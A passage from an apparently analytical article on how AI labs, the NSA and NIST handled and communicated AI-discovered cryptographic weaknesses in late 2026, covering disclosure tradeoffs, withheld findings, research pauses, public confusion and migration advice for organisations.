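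They would also make CIRG's work harder. Five of its 21 members list only institutions outside the US, and foreign citizens generally can't get American security clearances. One of Reuters' sources said some researchers at the labs might lose access to their own work for the same reason if the government classified it. The pause already conflicts with CIRG's request that labs publish their failed attacks, since a lab that has stopped attacking cryptographic systems has no new failures to report.

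### Whether CIRG knew

The first service CIRG lists on its website is advice on how to disclose a break, and the withheld findings seem to be the kind of case that service is meant for. By December 6, however, the group had published only its assessment of the lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI named no outside reviewers in their statement, and it is unclear whether any of CIRG's 21 members had been briefed on the withheld findings.

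Soghoian wrote that academic cryptographers had largely been silent about the private disclosures, which fits the promises of secrecy he described. Silence from the group's members would therefore not settle whether any of them had been briefed.

### What each route let people learn

The US government received both sets of results before the public knew of them, but only the lattice papers also went to independent cryptographers, who published an opinion on them.

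| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have had early access or a briefing | Several CIRG members, other outside cryptographers, the US government | The US government, Cloudflare |
| Independent assessment | CIRG's, published with the papers on November 30 | None published by December 6 |
| Systems affected | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory only | Some cryptography in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
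| Cost of an attack | Far more than 2^1000 quantum operations for the smallest versions | Not public |
| Who can check the result | Anyone | Only people with access |
| Publication of the method | November 30 | No date given |

On November 30, engineers at a payroll company that used ML-KEM for some connections and older algorithms for the rest, for example, could look up which systems the lattice attack concerned, see that it required far too much computation to be practical at real key sizes, and decide to carry on. If they doubted CIRG's opinion, they could ask another specialist to read the papers. They could also follow the group's advice and choose a larger version of ML-KEM in their next software update.

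After December 5, the same engineers knew that some of the cryptography they relied on was weaker than they had thought, and that NIST's new standards did not share the weakness. This gave them a good reason to move the rest of their connections sooner. They could list every place the company used older public-key algorithms, start by replacing those that protected the most sensitive data, and ask suppliers when they would support the new standards.

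But they could not work out how much to spend on going faster. If the weakness threatened key exchange, an eavesdropper who recorded payroll data last year might eventually read it, and the company would want to replace key exchange first. If it mainly threatened signatures, the company might want to secure software updates first. They also could not judge whether a longer key would be enough for an old machine that couldn't run ML-KEM. The NSA's suggested stopgap helps here, but the agency wrote it for government systems and did not explain what it protects against.

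For anyone able to migrate, moving to the post-quantum standards is the right choice whatever the withheld details are, but without them it is harder to judge how quickly to move. The details matter most to organizations that can't migrate soon and have to choose among imperfect fixes.

### The case for holding back details

In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". That is a good reason to look for them. Withholding the method and the name of the algorithm afterwards preserves that time.

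A warning without details is a compromise. If the agencies had stayed silent, few organizations would have hurried, and the extra time would have been wasted. On December 3, Knodel gave a different defense of waiting, arguing that a mathematical result may have little practical effect and that announcing it early can mislead people. This argument applies better to the days before November 30 than to the later warnings, because by December 2 the government thought the discoveries serious enough to act on.

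How much protection secrecy gives depends on how soon somebody else finds the same attack. Suppose, for illustration, that large online services can replace an algorithm in six months, hospitals and factories need six years, and a hostile state finds the attack after nine months. The large services would be safe by then, but the hospitals and factories would be exposed for more than five years. Publishing the attack immediately would still have been worse for both groups.

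The public evidence suggests that the weaknesses may not stay secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within the same few months, although they may not have found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If the findings were stolen, others would have them even sooner. The companies responded to that risk by restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their most capable models.

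The argument for withholding a known attack does not automatically justify stopping research. The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser's argument against slowing research, but did not mention in their statement that they had reportedly paused such research at the NSA's request. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans were not allowed to do.

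He is right that the US can't stop research abroad, but a delay could still be useful if it gave browsers and banks time to change their systems. However, a pause also stops American labs from finding the next problem before someone else does. The new limits on customers raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they wanted to prevent their models from helping to develop attacks on "widely used cryptography". A designer could in principle still use the models to test a new scheme that nobody has deployed, but many new schemes share their mathematics with old ones, so a filter may have trouble distinguishing these tests from attacks on schemes in use.

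### Complaints about the vague warnings

On December 3, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. It is hard to persuade companies to act quickly and stay calm without telling them what the danger is.

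Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticized the communications on the first evening, according to Mowshowitz's timeline. The timeline also shows how the official silence encouraged other people to comment. Elon Musk issued a warning just after midnight on December 3, then wrote about 29 hours later that there was "no immediate risk". Soghoian lists several outsiders, including Filippo Valsorda, who have guessed which algorithms the findings affect.

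On December 4 the investor Martin Shkreli posted a hoax claiming a proof that P = BQP. BQP is roughly the set of problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently, so the claim implied that ordinary computers could also solve them efficiently, including factoring large numbers. OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied it. The denial was useful, but it is risky for a lab to deny every false rumor, because if it later declines to comment on one, people will conclude that the rumor is true.

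Cryptocurrency owners had money at stake and no way to judge the risk. Reuters reported that Wednesday's announcement triggered a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin. The next day, four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to newer types of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. The owners may have been reacting to the warning, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

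Soghoian worries more about the effect on ordinary computer systems. He fears an upgrade as large as the Y2K repair of software that stored years as two digits, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. He cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the disruption network changes can cause.

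Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, replied that people were reading too much into the advisories. In Soghoian's summary, Joyce regards the migration as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. This view is consistent with the joint statement but harder to reconcile with Prince's advice, the same week, not to ignore or underestimate the warning. There was no published evidence to show whether Joyce or Prince was closer to the truth.

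Mowshowitz concedes that the communication was "not ideal", and VandeHei thinks the government and the labs acted sensibly overall. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and all three labs welcomed its specific guidance. The critics' best point is that the agencies could have been clearer without helping an attacker. They could have explained on December 2 that the lattice papers were a separate matter, as the companies did three days later. They could also have separated the new advice from the old in the NSA's guidance, or at least given a date for the next update.

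### Who should speak for the government

Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards that most companies follow. NIST's only statement that week named no algorithms, and the agency did not link to it from its home page or news pages. Soghoian stressed the irony that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had been the most useful source of technical information.

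The distrust has a practical basis, because the NSA also breaks codes. The weaknesses had always existed, so Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about them. Only people with access to classified information could answer. Intelligence agencies have kept cryptographic discoveries to themselves before. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's GCHQ, worked out essentially the same system as RSA in 1973, four years before RSA became public, and the British government did not acknowledge this until 1997.

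The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Soghoian considers the process biased. In this case the NSA urged people to move away from the affected cryptography, which an agency interested only in spying would have had little reason to do. But the NSA still has an intelligence interest in the weaknesses, because it could read traffic it has already recorded if an attack becomes practical.

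NIST would be more credible, though its independence has limits. In 2006 it approved a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon showed that whoever chose certain numbers in the design could have built in a back door. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. NIST would have to explain how it had checked the findings itself and which parts of its advice came from the NSA.

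Briefed cryptographers could not speak freely without ending the secrecy, but they could publish a rough range for the resources an attack would need, or tell organizations whether to replace key exchange or signatures first, without revealing the method. Each detail would give attackers a small clue, so they would need to agree with whoever found the weaknesses on what was safe to release. CIRG gave organizations this kind of practical advice about the lattice papers.
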